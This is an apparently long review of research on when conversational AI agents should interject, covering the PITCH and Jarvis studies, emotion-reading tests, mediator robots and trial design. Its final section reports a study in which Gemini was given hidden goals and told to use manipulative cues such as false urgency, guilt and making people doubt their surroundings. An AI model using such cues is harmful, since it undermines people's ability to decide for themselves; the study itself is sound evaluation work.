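Although the last version looks like the best compromise, most groups would probably prefer the one trained only on labelled examples, at least when the missed remarks aren't important. In every 100 turns, the assistant should speak in only about 14. The last version would make about 11 wanted remarks and 20 unwanted ones, while the version trained only on labelled examples would make about 7 wanted and 4 unwanted.

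A synthetic answer key has a more basic weakness because no real group reacted to the assistant's remarks. Nama and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to have the assistant speak one to three times per conversation, so a high score means that a system agrees with the choices GPT-4 Turbo made under that instruction.

Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or Stay Silent*, took the correct answers from existing conversations instead, using AMI meetings, company earnings calls and scripts of the television comedy *Friends*. After each utterance, they labeled every participant except the person who had just spoken, with "speak" for whoever spoke next and "silent" for the rest. This produced 120,160 decisions without anyone having to judge what good timing is.

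Like the recordings used to test turn-taking, this answer key allows only one outcome. Three annotators tried 360 of the *Friends* decisions and averaged 63.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. They got 82.7% right when someone had just addressed the character, but only 27.7% when others had mentioned the character without addressing them.

People who are unsure get about half of such yes-or-no questions right. A score of 27.7% means that the annotators usually expected the character to speak when the script had someone else speak. In one published example from this category, Chandler says "Get there faster Joey!" and Joey gasps as he finally understands. The correct answer is that Joey stays silent, because Chandler has the next line. But Chandler is talking to Joey, and a reply would have been natural.

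With extra training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.5% on *Friends*, well above the annotators, but it may have learned how the show's writers distribute lines. None of the participants in these conversations was an AI assistant. A perfect score would show that a model can predict what a participant will do, but people may want an assistant to speak much less often than a friend or colleague.

### PITCH: asking the participants

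Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked the people in a conversation when they would have welcomed a particular message. Their benchmark, PITCH (Proactive Intervention Timing in Chat), came out in October 2026. They collected the data in four phases:

1. **Conversation.** Groups of two to four people typed to each other for 15 to 25 minutes. They either discussed a research topic or planned a trip or event.
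2. **Messages.** They reread the transcript and wrote factual messages that could have helped, using search and an AI drafting tool if they wished.
3. **Timing.** Each person separately marked the ideal turn for each message to follow and the acceptable window around it. They could also say that the message should not appear at all.
4. **Deliberation.** They saw each other's choices and could change their own. In 85% of the judgments they revisited, they kept the same ideal turn.

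The 89 participants held 35 conversations, wrote 384 messages and made 1,091 judgments. Before testing models, the researchers used software to remove phrases, such as "as you mentioned earlier", that would have revealed where a message belonged. Every model gets the same message, so a poor result can't be due to a badly written contribution.

Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments rejected a message altogether, so PITCH provides a lot of evidence about when to make a useful contribution but little about whether a contribution is useful. An agent that writes its own messages would presumably produce many more unwanted ones.

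Participants agreed much more on windows than on exact turns. Everyone named the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but 77% of messages had at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. An individual's window typically covered six or seven turns. Some messages fitted in more than one place. For example, a snack suggestion fitted when the group first mentioned food and again when it returned to the subject much later.

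### Scoring a placement

The museum message illustrates the scoring. Priya prefers it after turn 20 and accepts anything from turn 18 to 24. Tom prefers turn 22, with a window from 20 to 26. Lena prefers turn 21, with a window from 17 to 22. The table gives scores for three possible placements.

| Measure | Turn 16 | Turn 18 | Turn 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's ideal turn | No | No | Yes |
| Inside someone's window | No | Yes | Yes |
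| Inside everyone's window | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Share for whom it is the ideal turn | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Share for whom it is acceptable | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

*Drift* is the distance in turns from the nearest ideal turn, and is negative for early placements. Turn 16 is four turns before Priya's ideal turn and one turn before the first window opens, so it is too early for everyone. Turn 18 suits Priya and Lena, but Tom would find it too soon. All three accept turns 20 to 22, which includes turn 21, although turn 21 is ideal only for Lena.

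The last two rows show the *endorsement share*, which can also be used to score people. To keep the score fair, a person's own vote doesn't count. Priya chose turn 20, which falls inside both other people's windows but matches neither of their ideal turns, so her shares are 100% and 0%.

### Deciding without knowing what comes next

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations, some with extended reasoning. In the live condition, the model sees the conversation one turn at a time and decides after each turn whether to insert the message. Once it decides to insert the message, it can't change that decision. In an easier version, it can see five turns ahead. In the easiest, it reads the whole transcript and picks a turn. The researchers also recruited online workers, who had not taken part in the conversations, to do the live task.

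| Who decided | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| People, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only messages for which participants' windows overlapped. The middle measure is generous, since a quarter of randomly placed messages land inside at least one participant's window, so the random row is a useful reference for it.

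The live models' usual mistake was speaking too soon. They placed 46.4% of messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0% after every window had closed. People also tended to be early, placing 39.7% of their messages before any window had opened.

The comparison between people and models is less clear than these averages suggest. The best live configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, found an ideal turn for 32.8% of messages, compared with 23.7% for people. The human figure has a margin of error of about five or six points, depending on whether it is based on 192 placements or 331, since Wang and colleagues report both numbers. They also removed workers who seemed to pick the first available turns without reading, which was sensible but probably made people look less premature.

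A model can often speak too early even if it rarely makes a mistake on any single turn, because small errors add up. Suppose it wrongly chooses to speak at 3% of turns, and the first window opens after 20 turns. The chance that it speaks before the window opens is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which isn't exactly true, but it shows how high accuracy on single turns can hide poor timing over a conversation. The best *DiscussLLM* model has about this error rate, with 96.6% accuracy on silent turns.

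The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that 13 of the models gave for deciding to speak. In 92.8% of cases, the reason given was that the message was relevant to the discussion. The models explicitly considered waiting in only 0.14% of cases. Relevance is a poor guide to timing. For example, a museum's opening hours become relevant as soon as anyone mentions the museum, and they may stay relevant for the next 30 turns.

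The test may explain part of this result. The prompt asked whether to insert the message "now" and did not suggest comparing this turn with later ones. The figures also cover only the turns at which models spoke, so they leave out turns at which a model considered waiting and then waited. A prompt that asked for the comparison would help show whether models can't weigh waiting or just don't do so unasked.

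### The hindsight problem

Much of the fall from 57.8% to 19.0% may be due to missing information rather than poor social judgment. The participants marked their ideal turns after the conversation had ended. Suppose Tom first mentions museums at turn 9, and the group starts choosing a day at turn 20. Priya can put the message after turn 20 because she knows the discussion gets there. An agent at turn 9 can't know this, and if it holds back, the group may never return to the subject. Speaking at turn 9 could be a reasonable bet, but PITCH would score it as premature.

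A live agent therefore can't be expected to score 100%, and nobody knows the highest achievable score. The online workers' 23.7% is the best available guide, though it may be too low, because people who know the others in a group can presumably anticipate where a conversation is going better than strangers can.

Comparisons of endorsement shares also need to account for hindsight. On average, 76.1% of the rest of the group found a participant's placement acceptable, while only 34.5% found a live model's acceptable. But participants had seen the whole conversation and each other's choices. Their figure was 67.7% before they saw those choices, and models that read the whole transcript scored 76.8%. With similar information, then, models recognise a good place for a message about as well as participants do, but they lack a way to anticipate one.

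Giving the live models the next five turns of conversation barely helped, perhaps because they were 11 turns early on average. They would have needed more of the upcoming conversation, or a way to estimate how likely a better moment was.

Like any recorded conversation, the transcript also doesn't change in response to what the agent says. If the agent had mentioned the museum's hours at turn 9, turns 18 to 26 might have been about something else. Asking people to rate a message when it actually appears would avoid both problems, but each group could then see it in only one place, so finding the acceptable window would take many more groups.

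Finally, PITCH covers only typed chat, where people can skim a message or ignore it. The typical message has 67 words, compared with ten for the typical turn, and would take about 27 seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute.

### Jarvis: speaking aloud in meetings

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, October 2026) tested an agent that has to take the floor. The agent, also called Jarvis, joins a Zoom meeting about a document it has already read. When the group gets a fact wrong or can't find one, the agent waits before speaking to see whether someone will correct or find it.

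At each turn, Jarvis checks the discussion against the document and separately checks whether the participants have resolved any earlier problem. It normally acts only after detecting the same unresolved problem twice, and it must find a sentence in the document to support what it says. It then waits for about two seconds of silence before speaking and stops if someone talks over it for half a second. In a separate test of interruptions, it stopped in 51 of 54 trials.

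Oh and colleagues planted errors and questions in synthetic discussions of 180 research papers so that they would know when Jarvis should speak. The planted events come in pairs that start the same way. In one version, a speaker misstates a number and the other speaker accepts it, so Jarvis should correct it. In the second version, the speaker who made the mistake notices it two turns later, so Jarvis should stay silent.

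| Planted event | What Jarvis should do | How often it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Question that nobody answers | Speak | 91% |
| Error that nobody corrects | Speak | 77% |
| Question that someone answers | Stay silent | 97% |
| Error that the speaker corrects | Stay silent | 97% |

The steps that make Jarvis hold back were essential. When the researchers removed them, it stayed silent for only 16% of the errors that speakers corrected.

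The 97% figure is still specific to these conversations, which have only two human roles and follow a fixed pattern. The speakers repeat an uncorrected error over the next two turns, but if the speaker is going to correct it, the other person first gives a brief, noncommittal reply. Jarvis waits until it has detected a problem twice, so it may often be able to tell the two cases apart by the repetition alone. Real people might repeat a wrong number several times before someone notices, or correct it without stating the right one.

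In the live study, Oh and colleagues ran 14 sessions with 23 people, in groups of two or three, plus a researcher who led the discussion and made deliberate mistakes. Jarvis acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors (62%) and 19 of the 32 errors that people made on their own (59%). The similar rates suggest the planted errors weren't unusually easy to catch. Jarvis also responded to 84 of 107 questions and gaps in people's knowledge. Of its 164 interventions, 163 were at least partly correct, and 85% of its decisions came within two turns of the problem.

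But 21 of the 164 interventions repeated a fact that a participant or Jarvis itself had already stated. Ten of these had been necessary when Jarvis prepared them, but someone gave the right answer before it could speak.

### Raising a hand first

In some parts of each session, Jarvis spoke as soon as it found an opening. In others, it raised a virtual hand and waited for the leader to invite it to speak. People rated hand-raising as less intrusive (4.70 out of 5 for "not intrusive", compared with 3.57 for speaking directly), but they didn't rate its timing as more appropriate. Everyone experienced direct speech first, so getting used to Jarvis may explain some of the difference in intrusiveness.

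Ten people preferred hand-raising, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depended. This supports offering hand-raising as an option, but it isn't evidence of a strong general preference, because a ten-to-five split could easily be due to chance.

Hand-raising deals with part of the timing problem by letting people decide when the agent speaks, since they know whether they are about to change the subject, but it adds delay. The typical wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted more than 50 seconds, and nine interventions expired because nobody responded within a minute. When a participant gave an answer before Jarvis could, Jarvis usually had its hand up at the time. Sometimes people read its answer on the screen and said it themselves, which may be the least disruptive way for an agent to contribute.

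All of this concerns facts that can be checked against a document. Oh and colleagues chose such problems because open-ended conversation has no set of correct answers to score against. Their study doesn't test whether Jarvis would notice that Lena has tried to speak three times, or that a joke would be unwelcome. In mediation, which the ProMediate benchmark covers, there is no source sentence to cite.

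Accuracy doesn't capture the social effect of a factual correction. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" that Jarvis kept correcting people about the paper, even though everyone in the study expected mistakes and a researcher was making many of them on purpose. A manager might react much worse to being corrected by an agent in front of a client, even if the correction is right and comes within two turns.

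## Reading and calming a tense group

A test of whether an agent can read a tense group has to start by asking the people in the group how angry they were. They know best, even if they hid it at the time, and there is no document to check against, as there was for Jarvis's corrections.

### Scoring guesses against what people felt

The psychologist William Ickes developed a method for this and called the skill it measures *empathic accuracy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* describes the usual procedure. Researchers film two people talking in an ordinary setting, such as a waiting room. Immediately afterwards, each person watches the film and reports the thoughts and feelings they had during the conversation, then guesses the other person's. Independent raters use a three-point scale to judge how closely each guess matches the other person's report.

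To test an agent, researchers can stop the film at the same moments and have the agent guess what the person was thinking or feeling. Suppose Omar hears in a meeting that his work is late, and later reports, "I was annoyed because nobody told me the date had changed." A guess that he was annoyed at not being told earns 2 points, a guess that he disliked the criticism earns 1, and a guess that he was bored earns 0. An agent that earns 11 of the 20 possible points over ten moments scores 55%. Someone who never saw the film would also earn a few points, because most people dislike hearing that their work is late. The raters should score some of these blind guesses too, to show how much the agent gained from watching.

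If the film stops only where someone felt something strongly, each stop gives the agent a hint. Stopping every two minutes avoids this. The agent should also see only what came before each stop, since a live agent can't see how the quarrel ends.

Outside observers' labels would be a cheaper answer key, but observers can misjudge feelings just as they can misjudge rapport. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) studied customer-service conversations and found agreement of only 0.21 (1 is perfect) between participants' own reports and observers' labels. Some participants who reported annoyance looked neutral to the observers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found similar limits in written text, for both human annotators and language models. The human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer.

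A model that learns from observers' labels can have the same weakness. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested such models against speakers' own reports. Concordance was about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was and about zero for how worked up the speaker was. Concordance for pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the topic mattered personally to the speaker, but a mediator especially needs to know how worked up people are.

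People's own reports can be wrong too. Some people won't admit to anger, and others remember a remark as more hostile than it seemed at the time because of what happened next. *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a large dataset of two-person conversations, includes both participants' descriptions of their internal states at moments they remembered and, for some of those moments, outside annotators' views.

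### When people feel differently

Language models already do well on some related tests. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 people at judging speakers' emotions in personal stories. The models read only transcripts, yet they were at least as accurate as the people, some of whom had watched the videos. Quarrels may be harder to read because people in them may be trying to hide their feelings, whereas someone telling a personal story usually wants the listener to understand how they felt.

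Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *The next frontier in mindreading?*, came closer to testing whether a model can read a group. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 15-minute film of four people at a dinner party, with 45 multiple-choice questions about what the characters felt, thought or intended. In six attempts, the model got between 36 and 40 right, compared with an average of 33.2 for 1,230 American students. The characters were fictional, so the answer key could not come from their own reports. As in written tests, each question also pointed the model to the relevant details, here the character and the moment.

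Reading a group also requires recognising the mix of emotions within it, an ability that *Emotional Aperture and Strategic Change* calls *emotional aperture*. *Assessing collective affect recognition via the Emotional Aperture Measure* (2016) introduced a test of this ability in people, based on changes in facial expressions. According to the Research Center for Group Dynamics' *Leaders who can read the crowd do better*, people's skill at reading individuals did not carry over to reading a crowd. An agent's high scores at reading single speakers are therefore weak evidence that it can read a group.

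Ickes's method can be used with groups if everyone reviews the film. In an invented example, Omar and Nadia are quarrelling over a budget while Ruth and Sam wait for them to finish. On a scale from 0 to 10, each person rates the tension they felt at one moment, and three agents estimate those ratings.

| | Omar | Nadia | Ruth | Sam | Group average | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
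| Own reports | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Agent A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent B | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent C | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

All three agents get the group average exactly right, but only Agent B would be much use. Agent A detects a mildly tense group and misses the quarrel. Agent C detects that feelings are split but would try to calm Ruth and Sam. A fair score therefore has to include the error for each person. Ratings also don't show who someone is angry with or what they are angry about, so researchers should keep Ickes's written descriptions alongside them.

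The members can also guess each other's feelings, which gives 12 guesses for each moment in a group of four. Their accuracy is a human standard set by people who were there.

### Robots that step into a conflict

An agent that reads a group well may still make things worse when it speaks. The best-known experiment on this is in *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (Jung, Martelaro and Hinds, 2015). Fifty-seven teams, with 114 participants in all, worked on a problem alongside a robot and a *confederate*, someone who works for the researchers but poses as a participant. The confederate criticised either a teammate's work or the teammate personally. In half the teams, the robot responded with a "repair", a remark that objected to the attack.

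Jung and colleagues were surprised to find that the robot's repair after a personal attack made teams more aware of the conflict, which they otherwise tended to suppress. Pettinati and Arkin (2019) cite another finding from this research, that participants thought better of the attacker when the robot rebuked the attack than when it made a general remark about the task. So greater awareness of a conflict isn't necessarily a failure. It might help a team deal with an insult or only make everyone uncomfortable, and a test has to measure which happens.

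As Pettinati and Arkin point out, the robot responded to single scripted insults and had no understanding of the relationship. The experiment therefore tests what happens after a rebuke, but not whether a robot can recognize when a rebuke is needed.

*Stop. I See a Conflict Happening* (Shen, Slovak and Jung, 2018) studied 32 pairs of children aged three to six. Each pair played for 50 minutes with Keepon, a small robot that announced when to change activities. For half the pairs, chosen at random, it also pointed out when a dispute over a toy was starting and suggested ways to settle it. These children were more likely to resolve their disputes constructively. Shen and colleagues concluded that flagging the start of a conflict was a key part of the robot's role. According to Pettinati and Arkin, however, experimenters controlled the robot, so the result shows the value of a well-timed prompt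 but not whether software could have detected the disputes.

In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020) used a NAO robot that ran without an operator. In each of 51 groups, three people and the robot played 30 rounds of a railway-building game in which everyone failed if one player did. After each round, the robot admitted mistakes, told personal stories or made jokes in some groups, gave neutral facts about the game in others, and stayed silent in the rest.

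People with the "vulnerable" robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between the people. Those with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and fun, though not more supportive.

Traeger and colleagues also measured how evenly people shared the talking. With three people, their formula is

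1.5 × |*s* − 1/3|

where *s* is one person's share of the group's talk. The result is 0 for an equal share and 1 for someone who does all the talking, while someone who does half of it gets 0.25. The average was 0.14 with either talking robot and 0.25 with the silent one. So a robot that said anything at all seemed to even out the conversation, but only the vulnerable one got people to talk more.

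This robot didn't have to read the group either, because its comments came at fixed points. It also had no quarrel to calm. More talk is a good sign among near-strangers playing a game, but in an argument it could mean the argument is getting worse.

Robots that decide on their own when to act have mostly relied on simple cues. Pettinati and Arkin describe a robotic lamp that shivered when arguing couples raised their voices above a set level. The shivering seemed to ease the tension for some couples, but a loudness threshold can't detect a hostile silence. In *A social robot mediator to foster collaboration and inclusion among children*, Gillet, van den Bos and Leite tested a robot that estimated how well children were collaborating and acted on that estimate. A third of the 39 children had recently moved to Sweden, and the aim was to include newcomers, which is related to calming a dispute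 but easier to plan for.

Pettinati and Arkin tried to detect strain from a speaker's loudness, speed, broken speech and head position. Their software looked for moments when the less powerful person in a pair withdrew or became hostile. Human raters had marked only 42% of the moments it flagged, and it found only 39% of the moments they had marked. Some people spoke loudly and fast because they were excited, while others rejected their partner in a monotone. Current audio models should recognise more than this software did, but Mangla's results suggest they may still fail to act on the quieter signs.

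### Simulated negotiations

Simulation lets researchers run the same conflict with and without a mediator. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation training, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer bargain over a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, and in the main comparison GPT-4.1 played the mediator. The "generic" mediator had simple instructions on when and how to speak. The "social" mediator first looked for misunderstandings, negative emotions, poor reasoning and breakdowns in communication, then chose the best of three possible responses.

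GPT-4.1 also did the scoring. It inferred each party's position on each topic from what they said, then rated how much each pair agreed, from 0 to 1. The rating covered their goals, understanding, terms, tone and way of making decisions. The main outcome is the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. The table shows this rise in percentage points for parties with different attitudes. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations.

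| Parties' attitude | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set attitude | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator helped most in relative terms when the parties were competing, but parties who were avoiding difficult topics did best with no mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. Differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

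GPT-4.1 also rated how well each intervention addressed the group's problems. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement improved faster over the next five turns. Liu and colleagues argue that good mediation often brings hidden disagreements into the open before resolving them, so agreement may fall first. That explanation is plausible, and Jung's teams give it some support, but the result would be the same if GPT-4.1 were a poor judge of what helps. Human annotators mostly agreed with its ratings, but they too were judging how the interventions read rather than what they achieved.

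The main outcome measures agreement rather than calm, so the score can rise when one party gives in while still furious. Like simulated callers, the parties have no real stake in the result.

Hale and Kim (2025), in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, tested GPT on KODIS, a collection of disputes. GPT chose to intervene more often in disputes with high frustration and in those that ended in deadlock, which suggests that it can detect when a dispute is going badly. In a second study, people judged GPT's interventions to be better placed, better justified and more likely to lead to a resolution than those of novice human mediators. But these people were also judging how messages read, and outperforming novices is easier than matching trained mediators.

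### How people's de-escalation skills are tested

Hospitals and police forces have a similar problem when they train staff to calm people down. They can't wait for a real crisis to test trainees, and no two crises are alike. They often use role-play with a trained actor, who might play a patient who has waited for hours and begins to shout. Every trainee faces the same patient, and observers score a recording, ideally without knowing whether it was made before or after the training.

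The observers use a scale that divides de-escalation into visible behaviours. For example, the De-escalating Aggressive Behaviour Scale was designed for nursing and has seven items, including staying calm, reducing the patient's fear and working towards an agreement.

Tests of agents could also use actors and observers, but some items on the scales would need to change. A synthetic voice can stay calm whatever happens, so an agent would get full marks for calmness without any skill. An item on keeping a safe distance would not apply to an agent without a body. The bigger limitation is that these scales rate the person doing the calming, so a nurse or an agent could score well while the patient stays furious.

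Pettinati and Arkin showed how an actor can create a conflict while still allowing it to ease. They paired each student with a confederate for a 15-minute discussion of whether people should be allowed to carry concealed guns on campus. A robot sat beside them, moving slightly but taking no part. The confederate always took the opposite side and began by dismissing the student's view. He then became more open if the student acknowledged his point or asked about it, and otherwise stayed dismissive.

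The 28 students in the analysis reported little emotional conflict, averaging between 1 and 2 out of 5, and said they had been able to express themselves. But two raters who watched the videos judged that the students failed to acknowledge the confederate in about half of their replies. The raters agreed with each other only moderately (about 0.5), and one was an experimenter. A trial should therefore collect both self-reports and video ratings, and use more raters who don't know its purpose.

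### A trial with actors

A trial of an agent could combine these methods. Each group has four participants and one actor who poses as a fifth, and they have 30 minutes to divide a sum of real money among local charities. The actor follows a script:

1. For five minutes, he cooperates.
2. For the next five, he dismisses other people's suggestions.
3. For another five, he accuses the others of ignoring him and refuses to compromise.
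4. After that, he adds no new provocation, and he softens whenever anyone acknowledges his complaint.

The researchers randomly assign each group to an active agent, a silent agent or a trained human mediator. The silent agent looks the same as the active one, and participants in both conditions are told that the agent may or may not speak. The actor will notice when the agent speaks and might unconsciously go easier on the group, so independent coders should check that he was equally provocative in every condition.

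The silent condition is necessary because many quarrels cool by themselves. People get tired, run out of arguments or remember that they have a task to finish. If average tension falls from 7 to 4 out of 10 with the active agent and from 7 to 4.5 with the silent one, the active agent accounts for only half a point of the drop. Liu and colleagues also ran the *ProMediate* negotiations between avoidant parties without a mediator. Otherwise, the social mediator would have appeared to raise agreement by 13 points.

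The silent agent can run the same software as the active one and log when it would have spoken. Researchers can then compare what happened after the first such moment in each condition. Later moments are harder to compare because the active agent will already have changed the conversation.

The human mediator shows whether anyone could have helped. If the mediator does no better than the silent agent, the quarrel may have been too mild or the actor too stubborn, and the trial is weak evidence about the active agent.

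The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the tension that participants report for the last ten minutes when they review the film. Other measures would help explain the result:

| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether people answer each other's points | A quarrel that stopped only because someone gave up |
| Each person's share of the talking | Someone who went quiet after the agent spoke |
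| How aware people were of the conflict | An agent that exposes a problem without resolving it |
| Private ratings of embarrassment and fairness | An agent that seemed to take sides |
| Whether the group finished the task | An agent that calms people but wastes their time |
| Willingness to work together a week later | Resentment that outlasted the session |

*What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (2023) points out that better task performance doesn't necessarily improve how group members get on, so task results need a separate measure. Researchers could add a rapport scale, but it should ask participants about the other people in the group as well as the agent. Participants should rate the actor separately because he was following a script.

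Even a good result would apply mainly to short arguments between people who barely know each other. A family that has had the same quarrel for ten years might react very differently to an agent's suggestion that they hear each other out.

### How many groups the trial needs

People in the same group experience the same quarrel, so their answers tend to be alike. The *intra-group correlation* measures this as the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between groups. The *design effect* shows how much information the similarity costs:

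design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of participants in each group and *r* is the intra-group correlation. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The 120 people in thirty such groups therefore provide only as much information as 120 / 1.6 = 75 independent people.

If the researchers ignored this and treated all 120 people as independent, an agent with no effect would produce a "significant" difference about 12% of the time instead of the usual 5%. Traeger and colleagues avoided this error by using a statistical model that accounts for groups. The calculation also assumes that the actors don't add similarities of their own, so each actor should work in all three conditions.

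Adding groups helps more than making them larger. If the same 120 people were in 15 groups of eight, the design effect would be 2.4, and they would provide only as much information as 50 independent participants.

Thirty groups divided among three conditions provide the equivalent of 25 independent people per condition. That gives the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 26 groups per condition, or 312 people in all. The researchers should also recruit extra groups in case of technical failures, which left Traeger and colleagues with usable data from only 153 of the 195 people they recruited.

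### Consent and stopping rules

Participants can't know beforehand that one of them is an actor, or the quarrel won't feel real. The researchers can still tell them that the discussion may become heated, that cameras will record it, that some details will be withheld until the end, and that they can leave at any time without losing their payment. Afterwards, the researchers should explain the deception, introduce the actor and let people withdraw their data. Everyone in a group appears in the same recording, so the researchers should specify in the consent form what happens to it if one person withdraws.

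Earlier experiments used similar safeguards. Traeger and colleagues secretly made each player fail two rounds, then told participants the truth about the game. Pettinati and Arkin also debriefed their participants. Two people in their study recognised the confederate as part of the research team, so a trial should ask participants about such suspicions before debriefing them.

The script should rule out threats and any insult about someone's appearance, background or health. A trained observer should watch each session live and end it if anyone asks to stop, makes a threat, cries or seems unable to leave. The actor also needs a signal to end the scene. The agent should have no say in whether a session continues, since the trial is testing its judgement.

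The trial as a whole also needs a stopping rule. Liu and colleagues warn that an AI mediator could unintentionally escalate a conversation that involves abusive language. Someone independent of the developers should review the number of halted sessions in each condition at set points and stop the trial if the active agent is clearly causing harm.

Researchers must keep halted sessions in the results. Suppose the active agent provokes three groups so badly that the observer ends their sessions, and the researchers exclude those groups as incomplete. The results would then cover only the groups the agent upset least, making it look better than it was.

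## Telling rapport from manipulation

An agent can use the same skills to calm a quarrel or to settle it in one side's favour. Suppose it notices that Nadia is tired of arguing with Omar about the budget. It could suggest a break or use that moment to press her to accept Omar's figures. Either way, her tension might fall, and she might rate the agent just as highly for warmth and attention.

A rapport score can't show whether an agent is good for its user. It reflects how a conversation felt to participants or looked to observers, not what the developer instructed the agent to achieve or how the user fared afterwards. Companies also have a reason to want rapport whether or not it helps anyone, because people who enjoy talking with an agent are likely to use it more.

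### What counts as manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. *Rational persuasion* is open about its goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

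A gym's voice agent might try to get a member to book a class. Saying "The six o'clock class is quieter, and you said you hate crowds" is rational persuasion if it is true. Saying "There are only two places left" is manipulation if there are twenty. Saying "Everyone else in your group has managed to come" to make the member feel ashamed is also manipulation.

Manipulation can do two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is damage to someone's ability to decide for themselves, which Akbulut and colleagues say manipulation always causes. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt works and the result is bad for the person. If the gym's lie gets the member to a class that does her good, the lie causes process harm but not outcome harm.

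Warmth is harder to classify. A friendly voice is no reason to book a class, but most people accept friendliness as ordinary courtesy. A sensible test is whether the influence would still work if the person knew its purpose. Members probably won't mind learning that the gym trained its agent to be pleasant, but they may mind if they learn that it becomes affectionate only when they try to cancel.

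### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in nine experiments, which covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

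The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Steered.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- **Unsteered.** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use such cues, and its prompt told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- **Control.** Participants read a set of cards, which also favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

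Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. One test asked for a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or speaking to an adviser. In the other, they could donate some of their bonus for taking part to a campaign group, put it into their investment plan or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

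*Efficacy* is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking with the model than after reading the cards. The study reports it as an odds ratio. If 40 out of 100 people change sides after talking with the model, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If 25 out of 100 do so after reading the cards, the odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33, and the odds ratio is 2.

*Propensity* is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. These are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on other people or groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. Another language model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.

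The steered model used a cue in 30.3% of its replies and the unsteered model in 8.8%. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred independently, about 84% of five-reply conversations with the steered model would contain at least one, compared with about 37% for the unsteered model. The 37% figure doesn't describe ordinary use of Gemini, because the unsteered model still had a hidden goal.

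The table shows the significant differences in outcomes.

| Domain | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Commitment in principle | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | None |
| Finance | Steered beat unsteered, and both beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | None | Both models beat the cards |
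| Health | Unsteered did worse than the cards | Steered beat unsteered and the cards | None | None |

On policy topics, the steered model used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the unsteered one, but their effects on people did not differ significantly. How often a model tries to manipulate people therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds, so a test has to measure both. A developer who counts only cues could miss an agent that changes people's minds without them. Counting cues is still necessary because a test that measures only changed minds could miss an agent that keeps trying to manipulate people and fails.

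Appeals to fear or guilt seemed to backfire, as people changed their beliefs and behaviour less often in conversations that included them. People changed their beliefs more often when the model maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. The model may also have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

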